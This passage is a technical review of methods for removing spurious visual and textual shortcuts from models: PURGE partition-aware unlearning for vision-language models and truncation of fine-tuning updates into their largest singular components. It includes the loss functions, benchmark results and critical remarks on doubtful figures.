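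Correcting for this shortcut would require knowing that people are the cue, detecting whether they are in the picture, and knowing how strongly they affect the particular answer. A bias toward certain option letters is easier to correct because the letters are known in advance and reordering the options doesn't change which content is right. The equivalent of averaging over orderings would be to average over versions of the picture with and without people, but editing people in or out can fail or change other evidence.

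### Unlearning a visual cue

A developer can train the model to stop using a spurious cue. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) introduces PURGE, which divides examples into a retain set, on which the model should keep its answers, and a forget set, whose answers it should become less likely to give.

The researchers built the retain and forget sets in three ways. One separates pictures into the object and its background, and another sorts examples by whether the model answers them correctly. The third, which gave the best results on most tests, uses four groups based on whether the object and its cue are each present. When the object is a boat and the cue is water, the retain set contains boats without water, and the forget set contains water without boats. The cues are found with SpurLens, a method by Hosseini and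 colleagues.

The training examples ask whether the object is in the picture. With the most successful of three losses, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log P_\theta(\text{yes})\right] + \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(\text{yes})}{P_{\theta_0}(\text{yes})}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

$P_{\theta_0}$ is the probability before unlearning, $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the push against "yes" weakens as its probability falls. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used, the push still has 89 percent of its initial strength when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

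Both sets consist of bias-conflicting examples, so in the training data a boat is present exactly when water is absent. The model could therefore learn the reverse shortcut and answer "yes" when there is no water. To test for this, two groups were left out of training. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy on them rose from 60 to 83 percent when both object and cue were present and from 45 to 70 percent when neither was, so it did not simply reverse the rule.

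For each version of PURGE, the researchers used about 8,000 retain and 8,000 forget examples from COCO. They froze the vision encoder and trained the projector along with small matrices added to the language model. These are the results for LLaVA-1.6-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy on held-out pictures | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Captions with an absent object (CHAIR) | 41.2% | 11.3% |
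| POPE, random | 67.2% | 98.1% |
| POPE, adversarial | 77.6% | 93.0% |

The POPE gains are doubtful because the starting scores are implausible. They imply that the original model falsely reported 20 percent of the randomly chosen absent objects but none of the absent objects that usually appear with those in the picture. Neuhaus and Hein found the opposite pattern in every model they tested. The unlearning paper also gives two scores for the same unlearned model on MM-SpuBench, 71.9 and 78.3 percent, compared with 59.7 percent before unlearning.

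To look for damage, the researchers counted answers that were right before unlearning and wrong afterwards. These made up 0.75 percent of the answers on MM-SpuBench and less than 0.4 percent on subsets of POPE and another hallucination benchmark. But the tests of multimodal models all concern hallucination or misleading cues, so they don't show whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as reading text in images.

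In a separate experiment with CLIP on Waterbirds, unlearning did give a lower average accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (90.9 percent versus 93.5), but its worst-group accuracy was higher (79.6 percent versus 54.4).

When only the language model was changed, 29.1 percent of LLaVA's captions still mentioned an absent object, compared with 11.3 percent when the projector was trained too. By changing the language model, Ma and colleagues repaired much of a failure caused by added answer options, but the LLaVA result suggests that some of the reliance on visual cues can't easily be corrected that way alone. Training the projector also gives the model more weights to adjust, however, so the comparison doesn't show where the shortcut was stored.

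The method also depends on labels and detectors. When the researchers checked the forget set with a second object detector, about 8 percent of the sampled pictures did not match their intended group. Some of these mismatched pictures may contain the object, and training on them would make a correct "yes" less likely.

### Discarding part of the fine-tuning update

PURGE requires known cues and further training. The method that Sun and Troitskii proposed in June 2026 needs neither, but they tested it only on text models. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights before fine-tuning from those after it and break the difference into components ordered by size:

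$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \widetilde{W} = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component is a simple pattern of weight changes, with vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ giving its direction and $\sigma_i$ its size. The corrected matrix $\widetilde{W}$ keeps only the $k$ largest components and drops the small ones, where fine-tuning is suspected of storing shortcuts.

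One study fine-tuned three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four text classification datasets. In one dataset, comments that mention certain social groups are more often labelled toxic. The study measured the accuracy gap between examples that follow the spurious correlation and examples that don't. Keeping 5 to 20 percent of the components narrowed this gap by 23 to 68 percent in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract mentions a reduction of up to fivefold, but a 68 percent reduction is only about threefold.

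These are the best results within the permitted loss of accuracy. The correction itself doesn't use group labels, but a developer needs a test set with labelled groups to measure the gap and find the right number of components.

Keeping the smallest components instead made accuracy collapse before the gap had closed, and keeping random ones gave results in between, so the order of the components matters. But discarding components also moves a model back towards its state before fine-tuning, and Sun and Troitskii accept that this may explain part of the improvement. In their experiment with the marked film reviews, it explains all of the improvement, because accuracy returned to its original level as they removed the update.

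For comparison, Sun and Troitskii trained models with LoRA, which learns small added matrices like those in PURGE. On the toxic-comment data, the smallest model had nearly the same accuracy gap with LoRA as after full fine-tuning, whatever the size of the added matrices. They infer that LoRA updates don't store shortcuts separately in their small components, but they don't report discarding components from these updates. LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning updates all of Vicuna's weights, so someone could at least try the method there. But the update also contains what Vicuna learned about using image vectors, which may not be confined to the large components. Discarding parts of the update also wouldn't remove any preference for "A" that Vicuna already had, because that preference would be in $W_{\text{base}}$.
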